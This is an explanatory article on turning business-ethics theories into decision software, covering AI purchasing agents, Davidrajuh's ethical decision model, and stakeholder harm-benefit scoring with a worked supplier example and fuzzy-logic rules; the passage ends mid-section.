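# Formalising ethical judgement in autonomous business decision software

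## Business ethics and the software that makes business decisions

Business decision software is any program that selects a commercial action for a company or recommends one to an employee: whom to lend to, what to charge, which supplier to use, whether to refund a customer. Many of these actions help some people and harm others. A company that wants its software to account for this must express ethical judgement in a form that a program can compute. The work usually starts from a conceptual model, which describes in words or diagrams what enters a decision and in what order. Formalising the model means replacing its words with numbers, rules and procedures. The ethical content comes largely from business ethics, and many of the methods come from machine ethics, a research area between computer science and moral philosophy.

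### Software that takes business decisions

The simplest kind of decision software is the rule engine, which applies if-then rules that people wrote. A scoring model uses data about a case to calculate a number, such as the probability that a borrower will repay, and the company sets the cut-off above which it lends. A newer kind is the language-model agent, a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as email or payments.

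Companies often combine all of these in one process. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, Mills (2026) interviewed Maik Taro Wehmeyer, the chief executive of Taktile, which makes a platform for financial decisions. Wehmeyer described an insurance claim in which an agent extracts the facts from the claimant's documents and compares them with the customer's coverage, and the insurer then applies its existing rules. Routine claims go through automatically and unusual ones go to a person. Wehmeyer would keep a fixed rule wherever the answer has to be the same every time, such as a policy against approving customers whose business is in a particular country. Agents would handle information that needs interpretation, such as an invoice in another language. Wehmeyer has a commercial interest in this approach, but purchasing software divides the work in much the same way.

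In November 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began letting AI agents buy products on its software marketplace. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that a company can give an agent a budget for certain products and set rules for which purchases go to a person. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president in charge, said that a company may require human approval for every purchase or let its agents buy freely within a category of products, and that the buyer is responsible for the guardrails. An executive at Vanta, a compliance firm that works with AWS, expected agents to take over small, frequent purchases while people stay involved in deals worth millions.

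AWS announced in *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) that an AI customer-service agent could look up an order, process a refund and update the customer's record without human intervention. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the company had since launched agents that predict returns as well as process refunds. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to agree binding contracts with suppliers, according to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026). The start-up Andon Labs runs experiments in which agents manage whole shops and cafés, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

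More than 75% of companies were not considering handing the full purchasing cycle to AI, according to a July 2026 report on the Russian technology news site CNews, *Бизнес использует ИИ в закупках, но не готов доверить ему выбор поставщиков*. The title translates roughly as "Business uses AI in purchasing but is not ready to trust it with the choice of suppliers".

### Why a refund or a supplier choice is an ethical decision

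Moriarty's *Business Ethics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the subject as the study of the ethical dimensions of productive organisations and commercial activities. This includes the production, distribution, marketing, sale and consumption of goods and services. The subject therefore extends well beyond scandals such as fraud or bribery, to practically everything that business decision software deals with.

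A refund decision determines who bears the loss when a product fails. If the software denies the refund, the customer bears the loss. If it grants refunds to people who abuse the policy, shareholders bear the loss, or other customers do through higher prices. A price determines who can afford the product. The choice of supplier moves income from one town to another and supports the working conditions at the chosen factory. These decisions have such effects whether or not anyone thought about ethics when writing the program. Software also applies the same policy to every case, so a careless rule that one clerk might have applied occasionally becomes the company's standard practice.

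A decision's stakeholders are the people and groups whose interests it affects, and some of them are easily overlooked. In the interview with Mills, Wehmeyer warned that a bank or insurer can automate more of its decisions and still do worse if the system approves bad loans or pays claims it should not. Those mistakes cost the institution money, whereas refusing a valid claim harms the claimant and can look like a saving in the insurer's accounts. Wehmeyer recommends tracking the share of cases the system declines, which would reveal a sudden change but not a rate that had been too high from the start.

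### An invented purchasing decision

The following case is fictitious. A company's purchasing software must award a one-year contract for packaging, and four suppliers have made offers:

- Offer A comes from the present supplier, a local firm. It is dear.
- Offer B is cheap, but the factory has a poor safety record.
- Offer C lies between A and B.
- Offer D is the cheapest of the four, but the supplier's owner is under sanctions.

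The stakeholders are the company's shareholders, its customers, the supplier's workers and the local community. Software that only minimised price would pick D, or B if D were excluded. Whether B is acceptable, and whether the company should pay more for A or C, depends on how the interests of the four groups compare. The supplier's workers are harder to define as a group, because each offer would employ different people.

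### Descriptive and normative models

Suppose a human purchasing manager chose B. One can ask why the manager chose it and whether the choice was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides the academic field along this line. Social scientists study business ethics descriptively, asking, for example, why people behave unethically or whether ethical conduct pays. Normative theorists ask what is ethical and unethical in business.

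Pimentel, Kuntz and Elenkov (2010), in *Ethical decision‐making*, built a descriptive model. It relates a person's attitude towards an ethical issue to their demographic characteristics and position in the organisation, the organisation's structure and climate, and the social and political features of the business environment. For the manager who chose B, the relevant factors might include seniority or a company climate that rewards savings. The authors recommend the model for training and for studying differences between groups. It suits both purposes, but it gives no grounds for preferring one packaging offer to another.

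The difference between descriptive and normative models matters a good deal once someone writes code. A program that faithfully reproduced a descriptive model would predict what managers do, including what they do under pressure from a bad boss, and the normative premise would have to come from another source. Similarly, a company that trains a scoring model on its past purchases and then lets the model award contracts turns a description of its old habits into a standard for new decisions. If its buyers used to overlook safety records, the software will probably overlook them too.

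### Three theories of business ethics

*Ethics and Information Systems* (Smith and Hasnas, 1999) sets out three normative theories that managers could use for ethical problems with computer systems, and applies them to a reported plan by the video rental chain Blockbuster to market its customer lists.

Under the stockholder theory, managers should increase stockholders' long-term profits without breaking the law or using fraud or deception. The usual argument for it is that stockholders put up the capital and managers act as their agents. Davidrajuh (2007), in *Exploring Ethical Implications of Personal Relationship in Dyadic Business Exchanges*, traces the theory to the economist Milton Friedman, who added that profit must come from open and free competition. In the packaging case, the theory rules out offer D because paying a firm whose owner is under sanctions would ordinarily be illegal.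 Offer B then looks best, unless an accident at the factory would interrupt deliveries or drive customers away.

Stakeholder theory requires managers to balance the interests of all stakeholders without violating the rights of any of them. Under this theory, the workers' risk of injury matters even if it never affects profit. Davidrajuh defines a stakeholder fairly strictly as a group that vitally affects the survival and success of the corporation or whose interests the corporation vitally affects. One packaging contract may not be vital to anybody at B's factory, so the packaging case needs the looser sense of the word, in which a group is a stakeholder if the decision affects its interests.

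Social contract theory starts from the idea that society allows corporations to exist and may expect something in return. It holds that managers should raise social welfare above what it would be without corporations, and must not violate basic principles of justice. Davidrajuh splits this into a welfare component, which requires a business to do society more good than harm, and a justice component, which requires it to seek profit legally and honestly and avoid injuring society. Under this theory, the town that stands to lose its packaging firm has a claim even if it buys nothing from the company.

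Each theory thus combines a goal with a limit on how to pursue it. A program can calculate progress towards the goal by adding up profit or welfare once someone has measured it. The limit is a prohibition, so more profit does not make fraud permissible. Software that handles only the goal leaves out part of every theory, including the stockholder theory.

Checking a decision against only the most demanding ethical theory can miss violations of less demanding ones. Davidrajuh ranks the stockholder theory as the least restrictive and the social contract theory as the most, but he shows that a choice can be acceptable under the social contract theory and still fail the stockholder theory. His example is friendship between a buyer and a seller from different firms. The social contract theory can permit the friendship if it brings society a net benefit, but the stockholder theory rules it out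 because it presupposes a free market in which friendship has no place. Offer A could have the same problem, because keeping the local supplier may be good for the town and still be a misuse of the shareholders' money.

Philosophers have not agreed on which of the theories is right. In *The Normative Theories of Business Ethics*, Hasnas (1998) noted that the stockholder theory was somewhat out of favour with business ethicists, while the stakeholder theory was widely accepted. He argued that the stockholder theory was more plausible than its reputation suggested and that the other two rested on weak foundations. A company that programs one theory into its software is taking a side in this disagreement, usually without saying so.

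The theories also don't specify how to measure the interests to be balanced. Davidrajuh concluded in 2007 that the mathematical models for calculating the benefits to the different parties were lacking. A year later, he published a decision model that could include equations.

The business theories draw on older, more general ones, which *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) summarises for engineers. A consequentialist considers an action good if it maximises well-being or utility, a deontologist if it accords with the moral rules or duties that apply, and a virtue ethicist if the person shows moral virtues, such as benevolence or courage, in acting that way. A consequentialist could refuse offer B because the injuries outweigh the saving, a deontologist because the company has a duty not to profit from dangerous work, and a virtue ethicist because a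 decent buyer would not sign. Machine ethics researchers have seldom used virtue ethics, because it is unclear what character a machine has and rules are easier to program.

### Moor's kinds of ethical agent

Software varies greatly in how much business ethics is built into it. The philosopher James Moor proposed the distinctions that the field still uses, and his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* explains them in plain terms. He counts software as a robot.

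An ethical impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. One of Moor's examples is a digital watch that helps its owner keep appointments. Purchasing software that simply picks the lowest price is also an ethical impact agent, because it affects the workers at B's factory even though nothing in its code refers to them.

An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. A cash machine must pay out the right amount, and it often limits how much a customer can withdraw in a day. The budgets and approval rules on the AWS marketplace are safeguards of this kind, as is a check that blocks any supplier on a sanctions list. The check would stop offer D, but it would not help choose between A, B and C, where legitimate interests conflict.

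An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about varied situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Purchasing software would qualify if it represented the risk to the workers and the loss to the town, compared them with the price, and could give its reasons for recommending C. Moor separates such software from full ethical agents, which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example. He thought engineers could set full agents aside, since they can build explicit agents without settling whether a machine can be conscious.

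Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, called explicit ethical agents futuristic. By 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues could review 48 systems explicitly sensitive to ethical variables, although they included designs described in enough detail to build as well as finished programs. They also criticised Moor's scheme because it does not define an agent or distinguish between technical designs. They describe an explicit agent as one whose normative premises are directly present in its programming or reasoning process, which is more useful to engineers because it gives them something to look for.

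The border between implicit and explicit ethical agents is not sharp. Moor allowed that the two may differ only in degree, and that one agent can be of several kinds. A program that only runs a sanctions check is an implicit agent. If developers add a rule about factory safety, then an exception for suppliers that are improving, then a procedure for handling conflicts between the rules, at some point the program is processing ethical information.

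Language-model agents are even harder to classify. When asked about offer B, such an agent can write a paragraph on worker safety worthy of a conscientious buyer. But its premises come partly from the company's instructions and partly from training, and nobody can look up what training contributed the way they could look up a rule. Moor thought the most convincing test of an ethical machine would be the quality of its justifications. Wehmeyer's main worry about agents in finance is that an agent "gets something wrong in a way that looks right", which is a reason not to rely on that test alone.

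Moor also considered the objection that there is no algorithm for ethics, and so nothing to program. He replied that people have no such algorithm either and still make good ethical decisions, and that computers often find acceptable answers where no method yields the best one. He expected the attempt to be worthwhile anyway, because programming an abstract idea forces people to refine it. For example, a manager can accept an instruction to balance stakeholders' interests without ever saying what it means, but a program cannot rank offer A against offer C until someone has decided how much more to pay for packaging in return for a safer factory or a local job.

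## A 2008 decision model built to hold equations

Davidrajuh (2008), in *A Computing System to Assist Business Leaders in Making Ethical Decisions*, proposed software that takes a business opportunity as input and produces an ethical business decision. Davidrajuh, a researcher in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Stavanger in Norway, had already worked on the commercial side of the problem in his doctoral thesis, *Automating Supplier Selection Procedures* (2001). He split supplier selection into three stages and automated the middle one, which includes choosing among bidders.

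He gave several reasons for wanting a program to deal with ethics as well. People judge an ethical decision by many criteria at once, including the decision-maker's values and intentions and the likely outcome. Leaders differ in their moral development, and their situation affects how they behave. He thought a program could help them identify problems systematically, and that its "formal assurance" could give them solid backing when they carry out their decisions. The second benefit is doubtful because, if the leader chose the weights, a favourable result is largely the leader's own opinion with the added authority of a calculation.

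The chapter is inconsistent about how much the software should do. Its title refers to assisting leaders, but the text describes a system that makes ethical decisions autonomously. Brenner's *A Computerised Business Ethics Expert System* aimed more modestly to help business people consider all the relevant issues when they assess a decision. The user of such a tool can notice if it omits the supplier's workers, but an autonomous system has to identify all the relevant issues by itself.

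### The models Davidrajuh started from

Davidrajuh first surveyed existing models, including one from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. The model, which Lessig also set out in *The Law of the Horse* (1999), an essay on regulating the internet, names four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, the market and architecture. Law threatens punishment after a violation. Norms do too, but a community, not a government, enforces them. The market regulates through price. Architecture is the physical world as people find it, such as a wall that nobody can see through, and online the software takes its place. Davidrajuh had applied the model to business in 2007. For example, two people who agree a deal by telephone must both be available at the same time and then document what they agreed.

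Lessig wrote that the net regulation of a behaviour is "the sum of the four effects", but he attached no numbers or units to the effects.

According to Davidrajuh, Lessig counted ethics among social norms such as dress codes. The philosopher Richard Spinello objected that the fundamental principles of ethics are valid everywhere and should direct how law, markets, software and norms regulate people. His essay *Code and moral values in cyberspace* argues that any theory of such regulation should give ethical principles a privileged position. In the packaging case, a principle against endangering workers would then govern the purchasing policy, the contract terms and the program. Spinello's revision gives ethics authority over the other considerations, but a program would still need a way to apply the principle to a particular factory.

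The remaining models came from research on why managers behave as they do. *A Behavioral Model of Ethical and Unethical Decision Making* (Bommer, Gratto and colleagues, 2013, reprinted from 1987) grouped the influences on a manager into social, legal, professional, work and personal environments, plus the manager's individual attributes. Davidrajuh rearranged these into six environments, using "personal" for the individual attributes and "private" for family and peers. He reports that Walstrom's 2006 empirical study found the social and legal environments to be the strongest influences on decisions in information ethics. *Individual characteristics and ethical decision‐making in an IT context* (Haines and Leonard, 2007) instead found large effects of personal characteristics. Gender had the strongest effect, and ego strength, roughly the firmness of a person's convictions, also had a strong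 effect.

Davidrajuh thought it obvious that all these models allow only qualitative reasoning, because they have no place for mathematical modules. He was right that none of them can rank offer A against offer C, but the lack of numbers is only part of the problem. Haines and Leonard measured effects, and a programmer could compute with such measurements, but the result would still be a descriptive model, which predicts what a manager will do.

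### Three processes and a missing equation

Davidrajuh's own model consists of three processes, in this order:

1. Initialisation identifies the stakeholders and the environments involved in the issue.
2. Establishing the connected system means determining each stakeholder's rights, responsibilities and relative weight.
3. Measurement means setting up "governing equations" that combine stakeholders and environments, measuring the harm and benefit to each stakeholder, and deciding by the net result.

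For the packaging contract, the first process would list the shareholders, the customers, the supplier's workers and the local community, along with the relevant law and the company's policies. The second might record that workers have a right to a reasonably safe factory and state how much their interests count relative to the shareholders'. The third would measure how each offer affects each group and select an offer.

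The chapter does not give a governing equation. The simplest one that fits the description is

T = w₁(b₁ − h₁) + w₂(b₂ − h₂) + …

where b and h are the benefit and harm to a stakeholder, w is that stakeholder's weight and T is the total for one option. This is only one reading, and another would give different decisions. Suppose that one option brings the first group 4 units of benefit and the second group 2 units of harm, while another option leaves both groups as they were. With equal weights, the equation favours the first option. A rule that protects whichever group comes off worst favours the second. Davidrajuh's phrase "net harms and benefits" does not settle which of the two a builder should program.

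It is also unclear what the equation should cover. In the first process, the model's "elements" are stakeholders. A few paragraphs later, Davidrajuh's list of elements includes leaders, shareholders, laws, the market, social norms and all six environments. A packaging contract can benefit or harm shareholders, but it is hard to say what would benefit the legal environment. A builder would have to restrict the equation to people and groups, and handle the law separately.

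Davidrajuh published related versions of the proposal in 2008. *Modeling Ethical Decision-Making* considers an autonomous system for online decisions. The abstract of a journal article, *A conceptual model for ethical business decision making*, describes a model that was developed with an approach called the Theory of Connection and "supports inclusion of mathematical modules".

### Four offers in the flow diagram

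The chapter's flow diagram takes a business opportunity through four stages, each with a yes-or-no test of whether the result is satisfactory. At the first stage, the opportunity must be legal and fit the company's goals. At the second, the companies form a business relationship under their professional codes of conduct. At the third, they make business decisions meant to increase profits, and the decision-makers' personal goals, colleagues and families influence the outcome. The fourth stage analyses the ethics of those decisions, and here Davidrajuh gives the main role to religious, cultural and social values and to the decision-maker's own morality.

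Offer D fails at the first stage because the supplier's owner is under sanctions. Davidrajuh gives a similar example of a legal rejection, in which an American company receives a business opportunity from a company in Cuba. The check needs a list of sanctioned people and a record of who owns the supplier, since the firm's own name may not be on any list. Once the program finds the match, it discards the offer before the low price enters any calculation. This order is right because if the program added sanctions up with the other harms, a low enough price could outweigh them.

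In Lessig's terms, the check turns law into architecture. The program blocks the order before the company can pay D's owner, but the law would punish the company only after it had paid. Lessig's "ex post" sanction is an ordinary punishment that follows a violation. Davidrajuh's chapter obscures the difference between law and architecture by describing such a sanction as a law that retroactively criminalises conduct.

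If the company's goals include a price ceiling for packaging and offer A is above it, the system would discard A immediately at the same stage, without considering the town's loss. An early yes-or-no test suits a legal prohibition, but a company that wants to weigh price against local jobs has to keep price out of that test.

Offers B and C would probably pass the first stage. A code of conduct might stop B at the second if it is specific enough about factory safety, but codes often aren't. Bommer and colleagues cite a survey in which chemical engineers applied their profession's code to a set of cases and differed considerably about what was ethically correct. If B survives, the third stage is likely to select it because it is more profitable than C. The ethics test then examines a choice already made for profit. It can reject B, but the diagram follows a single opportunity and has no step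 for comparing B with C. A builder would do better to keep every lawful offer until the last stage and compare them there.

### Three layers and fuzzy logic

Davidrajuh divided the software into three layers. The planning layer predicts the possible outcomes of a scenario, checks whether the opportunity is valid and generates goals for the layer below. The inference layer contains four inference engines, one for each stage of the flow diagram. Each engine derives a decision from data, and buffers between the engines store the intermediate decisions. The data layer holds databases for the separate environments, such as a legal database.

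The databases may be in different places, so web services deliver their contents. Ontologies, which formally describe what terms mean and how they relate, help the system combine this data into usable information. Software agents find the right services and return the answer to the engine that requested it. These agents are much simpler than the language-model agents that companies now use for purchasing.

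With this layout, when a government adds a name to its sanctions list, the company can update the legal database without changing the inference engine. The stored intermediate decisions could also show at which stage an offer was eliminated. Davidrajuh concluded that the system would have to be adaptive, with software agents that learn about changes in the environment and update the databases. This works well for a sanctions list but is riskier for social values, because the data the agents collect could gradually change the company's ethical standards without anyone deciding to change them.

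Davidrajuh suggested using fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this factory is safe" can be partly true, for the mathematical models inside the engines. His reasons were that fuzzy logic filters out inaccuracies in the inputs and makes a system easier to model than linear programming or similar methods, which optimise an exact formula under exact constraints.

The second reason is plausible, because much of what a buyer knows about a supplier comes in words. *Development of a supplier selection model using fuzzy logic* makes a similar point, that human assessments are partly subjective and often do not fit a purely numerical scale. The first reason is overstated. Fuzzy logic can reduce the effect of a small error near a cut-off, but if an inspector wrongly reports that B's factory is safe, the calculation will be wrong too. The method also does not produce weights. In the supplier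 selection model, the decision-maker still had to state how important each criterion was.

### Influences on a decision and reasons for it

The most serious fault in the design comes from the models that Davidrajuh borrowed. Bommer and colleagues wanted to identify the factors that lead managers to act ethically or unethically, and they state that their paper is not prescriptive. They also note that only some of these factors enter into a manager's moral reasoning. Davidrajuh put the factors into a system that is supposed to make ethical decisions, without separating those that enter into moral reasoning from those that only influence behaviour.

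Citing earlier research, Bommer and colleagues write that the probability of detection affects risk-taking more than the size of the expected consequence does. This may well be true of managers, but a purchasing program would be worse if it rated offer B more favourably because inspectors seldom visit the factory. The case against copying the effect of gender in Haines and Leonard's study is even clearer, since B's workers face the same danger whether the buyer is a man or a woman.

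Some environments contain both influences and reasons. A law or a sound code of conduct influences managers' behaviour and also gives them a reason to act, while a manager's ambition usually only influences behaviour. Anyone who builds on the six environments therefore has to check each item in them and keep only those that could justify a decision.

The research on influences is still useful to the company for designing the organisation around the software. Bommer and colleagues looked for factors that a company could change to make ethical choices easier. They argued that many managers follow society's general values at work only when professional codes or company policy and culture include them. If they are right, that is a reason to write such values into purchasing software, which would apply them even if a busy buyer neglected them.

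### Economic benefit and friendship between buyer and seller

Davidrajuh proposed listing everyone a decision may affect and then evaluating the net economic benefit to each. This measure is reasonable for shareholders but poor for the workers at B's factory. An injury would appear in the calculation as medical bills and lost wages, so the same injury would count for less if the worker earned less. A contract that raised wages slightly might count as a net benefit to the workers even if more of them had their fingers crushed. The second process does include the workers' rights, but the third doesn't use them, because it decides by net harms and benefits.

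The chapter also repeats the ranking of the three business theories by restrictiveness, although Davidrajuh had shown in 2007 that the ranking fails for friendships between buyers and sellers. He meant friendships that grow out of long business dealings and eventually become the decisive factor in them, especially where employees work without direct supervision by their company's leaders. Because of this exception, a program cannot save effort by checking only the social contract theory.

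Such a friendship can lower the cost of doing business and so raise profits. This counts in its favour under stockholder theory, although Davidrajuh finally rejected the friendship under that theory. Under stakeholder theory, the answer depends on who gains, because the friendship might benefit the two employees and the shareholders while harming customers.

Offer A comes from the present supplier, so it could easily involve a friendship of this kind. Davidrajuh expected the social cost of ending such a relationship to fall mainly on the two individuals and very little on their organisations, and he knew of no tool for measuring it. In the chapter's flow diagram, the friendship would most naturally enter at the third stage, among the private influences, and could sway the choice towards A. Unlike the 2007 paper, which treats friendship as something to evaluate, the diagram only lets it shape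 the decision. The ethics test at the fourth stage might catch the problem, but only if someone had entered the friendship into the program.

### What a builder would still have to supply

Several of Davidrajuh's choices remain sound. The system identifies the affected groups before it calculates anything, and it applies the law before it compares benefits. Setting the weights is separate from measuring the harms, so two managers can agree on how dangerous B's factory is and still argue openly about how much the danger should count.

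There is no evidence on how well the design works. Davidrajuh named validation as a necessary step, including whether anyone could program the system. The chapter reports no test, only his belief that suitable mathematical models were possible because the enabling technologies already existed. Anyone who wanted to build the system would have to supply at least the following:

- a rule for deciding which groups belong on the list of stakeholders;
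- a scale for harms and benefits that can represent an injury as well as a saving;
- the weights, and a decision about who may change them;
- the governing equation, including whether a large gain for one group can make up for a grave harm to another;
- a way for rights to limit the result;
- a standard for passing the final ethics test;
- a rule for when a person takes over.

The weights require a common scale. If the program measures shareholders' savings in euros and workers' danger in injuries per year, a weight of one half for each group means nothing until someone decides how many euros correspond to an injury.

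## Describing a case and scoring its harms and benefits

The file on a packaging supplier might contain prices, delivery records, an inspection report on the factory and a letter from the town council. To compare offers from different suppliers, a program needs a harm-benefit score for each stakeholder under each offer. Someone therefore has to list the people the decision affects, decide which features of the case count, choose a scale and score each offer on it.

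### Listing the people affected

A purchasing department can take a starting list of stakeholders from EU rules on company reporting, although these rules govern what companies disclose, not whom they buy from. EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), the general part of the EU's sustainability reporting standards, lists the typical groups as workers in the company and along its supply chain, local communities, and consumers. Nature may count as a silent stakeholder. The standard applies to financial years from 1 January 2027, according to EFRAG's *European Commission Publishes Delegated Act on Revised ESRS* (2026).

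Applying the checklist to the packaging contract reveals people missing from the list of four stakeholders. "The supplier's workers" means the staff of whichever supplier wins. If B wins, A's staff may lose their jobs, but the calculation includes them only as members of the local community. It doesn't include workers at the paper mill that supplies B at all. Leaving a group out has the same effect as scoring it zero for every offer, and the total doesn't reveal the omission. EFRAG suggests trade unions and civil society groups as proxies for affected people, and a union might well notice that A's staff are missing.

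Language models can also suggest groups that a buyer would forget. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that judges whether a chatbot would do harm by answering a request. For each request, a language model lists the stakeholders, the actions that might help or harm each one, and the effects of each action. The models that produced the training data listed more than ten stakeholders per request on average. For a question about the causes of the Rwandan genocide, the list included survivors' families, historians and the chatbot's developers.

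A long list can also distort the score, because the program adds up effects over all stakeholders. If the list has separate entries for B's machine operators and B's packers, the danger at the factory can count twice as much as it would with a single entry for B's workers. A company should therefore choose the groups before it scores anything, and use the same groups for every offer.

### Choosing the features that count

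*Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) separates the facts of a situation from the moral objectives that a program should pursue, such as minimising harm. This distinction helps in choosing which facts to describe when a file contains many. B's accident record belongs in the description because it is relevant to the company's objective of protecting workers. The description can omit facts that are relevant to none of the company's objectives.

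EFRAG judges the severity of a harm by its scale (how serious it is), its scope (how widespread it is) and whether anyone can put it right. Any one of these can make a harm severe. At B's factory, a scorer would want to know what kind of injuries occur, how many workers face them and whether the injured recover. The program should store these answers with the score, because −3 could stand for many sprained wrists or for one lost hand.

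EFRAG accepts a qualitative analysis where it is enough for a company to decide which impacts to report. Such an analysis is not enough for a program that has to weigh B's danger against A's price.

### The score table

The scale runs from −5, the gravest harm, to +5, the greatest benefit. Zero also needs a definition. In this case, a stakeholder scores zero if they do as well as they would under an ordinary packaging contract at the average market price with a supplier from another region.

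| Offer | Shareholders | Customers | Supplier's workers | Local community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| B | +4 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| C | +2 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Offer A costs more than average, but its deliveries are reliable, its factory is safe and the jobs stay in town. B saves the most money, and a little of the saving reaches customers through lower prices. Its factory is dangerous, and its lorries would add to the traffic in town. C saves a moderate amount and has a slightly safer factory than usual. D has no row because the sanctions check has already removed it.

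The choice of zero can affect how an offer is judged. If zero meant the present contract with A, then A would score 0 for every stakeholder, B would score (+5, −1, −5, −3) and C would score (+3, −2, −1, −2). The gaps between the offers would stay the same for each stakeholder, so a weighted sum would rank them in the same order. But C's score for workers would fall from +1 to −1 without any change at C's factory, and a company rule against harming workers would then count against C.

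### Comparing harms to different people

Adding up a row requires assuming that a point means the same for every stakeholder and that all steps on the scale are the same size.

The first assumption is hard to defend as a measurement, because no observation of B's workers and the company's shareholders could show that the saving is four thirds the size of the danger. The saving might be spread over thousands of shareholders who would never notice it, while the danger falls on the people at the machines. Yet a buyer who signs with B has treated the saving as more important than the danger, even without scoring either. Some comparison of this kind is therefore hard to avoid when awarding the contract, but that doesn't make any particular score right.

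Written descriptions of the levels at least fix what a point means for each group. A company might define −3 for workers as a real danger of injuries that need hospital treatment, and +4 for shareholders as a saving above a stated sum. Without such descriptions, a score from one company is hard to apply at another. Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24*, which reproduces a United Nations principle on business and human rights with its commentary, treats severity as relative to the other human rights impacts the company has identified. Relative severity is enough for deciding which problem to tackle first, but scoring by it would let a company with terrible factories give B a mild score.

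EFRAG also requires companies to assess benefits separately, without netting them against harms. A purchasing program eventually has to compare the two, but it should keep them apart until then so that slightly better wages at supplier B don't hide the danger at its factory.

The assumption of equal steps can change the result. If only shareholders and workers are counted, with equal weight, A and B tie, since −1 + 2 and 4 − 3 both equal 1. But if the step from −2 to −3 represents four times as much harm as each of the two steps before it, B's danger is worth −6 and its total falls to −2, well below A's 1.

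Li and colleagues' program labels each harmful effect as minor, significant, substantial or major, and records how likely and how immediate it is. It multiplies the weights for these labels by a weight for the kind of harmful action, then adds up the products. The researchers fitted the program's 28 weights to 500 requests already labelled as harmful or harmless. In the fitted version, minor harms had almost no weight, and the three higher grades all had the same weight. A benefit had 7.59% of the weight of a comparable harm, so about thirteen such benefits would offset one harm.

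The program classified requests well, with an average F1 score (a common accuracy measure where 1 is perfect) of 0.81, while competing systems stayed below 0.72. But its weights were fitted to yes-or-no labels for chatbot requests, and a purchasing program should not copy them. Unlikely effects, for instance, received a weight close to zero. A fatal accident in any one year may be unlikely even at a bad factory, so a purchasing program using these weights would give it almost no weight. EFRAG, by contrast, gives severity precedence over likelihood for potential harms to human rights.

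*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) would avoid the problem by ranking harms instead of numbering them. It argues that numerical severity scores are often arbitrary, and cites research in which curators of an AI incident database gave the same incident different ratings. Its measure uses only the order of the severity levels to show where different kinds of harm are concentrated. Ranking the packaging offers for each stakeholder does not eliminate any of them. A is better than C for three stakeholders and worse for shareholders, while B is better than C for two and worse for two. No offer is best or worst for everyone, so the company needs to say how large the differences are, even if only roughly.

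### Doubt about the facts

The inspection report on B may be wrong. Suppose that it has a 70% chance of being right, in which case the workers' score is −3, and a 30% chance of being wrong, in which case the factory is slightly safer than usual and the score is +1. The expected score multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds the results:

0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × (+1) = −2.1 + 0.3 = −1.8

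If p is the probability that the report is right, the expected score is 1 − 4p. This is negative whenever p exceeds 25%, so the company can conclude that B is probably bad for workers without knowing p exactly. Each increase of ten percentage points in p lowers the score by 0.4.

However, the factory is either dangerous or it isn't, and the average of −1.8 describes neither case. A minimum score of −2 for workers, for example, would exclude B at −3 but admit it at −1.8, so doubt about a bad report would work in the supplier's favour. The program should keep the worst plausible score alongside the expected one. Sending another inspector is often better still, because a score based on the factory's actual conditions can then replace the average.

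The calculation covers only doubt about the report. The score of −3 already includes the risk of an accident at a dangerous factory, so multiplying it by the yearly accident rate would count that risk twice.

Upreti and colleagues propose, at a conceptual level, a more general formula that multiplies the probability of each fact by the priority of each moral objective given that fact, and then by the value of an action in that light. The program adds up the products and picks the action with the highest total. The formula makes the probabilities of all the facts sum to 1, which is correct only if exactly one of them is true. Yet two of the paper's medical examples, a critical condition and a history of heart disease, can both be true of the same patient. A builder should instead assign probabilities to complete descriptions of the case, such as "the report is right" and "the report is wrong".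 The formula also treats the priority of an objective as a probability, although it is a weight that expresses how much the objective matters.

### Fuzzy scores for vague words

Fuzzy logic, which Davidrajuh recommended for the calculations, deals with a different kind of doubt. A company may know exactly what happens at B's factory and still be unsure whether to call it a moderate harm or a serious one. A membership function gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a word fits. For a harm of size h between 0 and 5, a company could define:

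- moderate(h) = h/2 for h up to 2, then (4 − h)/2 up to 4, and 0 above that;
- serious(h) = 0 for h up to 2, then (h − 2)/2 up to 4, and 1 above that.

A harm of size 3 is then moderate to degree 0.5 and serious to degree 0.5. At size 2.5, the degrees are 0.75 and 0.25. These degrees measure how far each label applies, not the probability that it applies. A new inspection could remove uncertainty about the harm's size, but if it confirmed that the size was 3, both degrees would stay at 0.5.

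A fuzzy rule might state that if the harm to workers is serious and hard to reverse, the ethical risk is high. To apply such a rule, *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) takes the smallest degree among the conditions and multiplies it by a certainty factor, which expresses how strongly the experts believe the rule. If B's harm is serious to degree 0.5 and hard to reverse to degree 0.8, and the factor is 0.9, the risk is high to degree 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the rule used "or" instead of "and", the program would take the largest degree, and the risk would be high to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

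A drawback of taking the minimum is that only the weaker condition affects the result, which would stay at 0.45 even if the injuries at B's factory were completely irreversible. Whoever draws the membership functions also has considerable influence over the result. If "serious" had reached its full degree at 3, the same harm would have counted as entirely serious.

### Checking a fuzzy risk model

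Dyoub and Lisi's main contribution is a way to check such rules before anyone relies on them. Their example is a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again at once. It rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10. Fuzzy rules turn the two ratings into a risk of physical harm, and further rules map that risk to an action.

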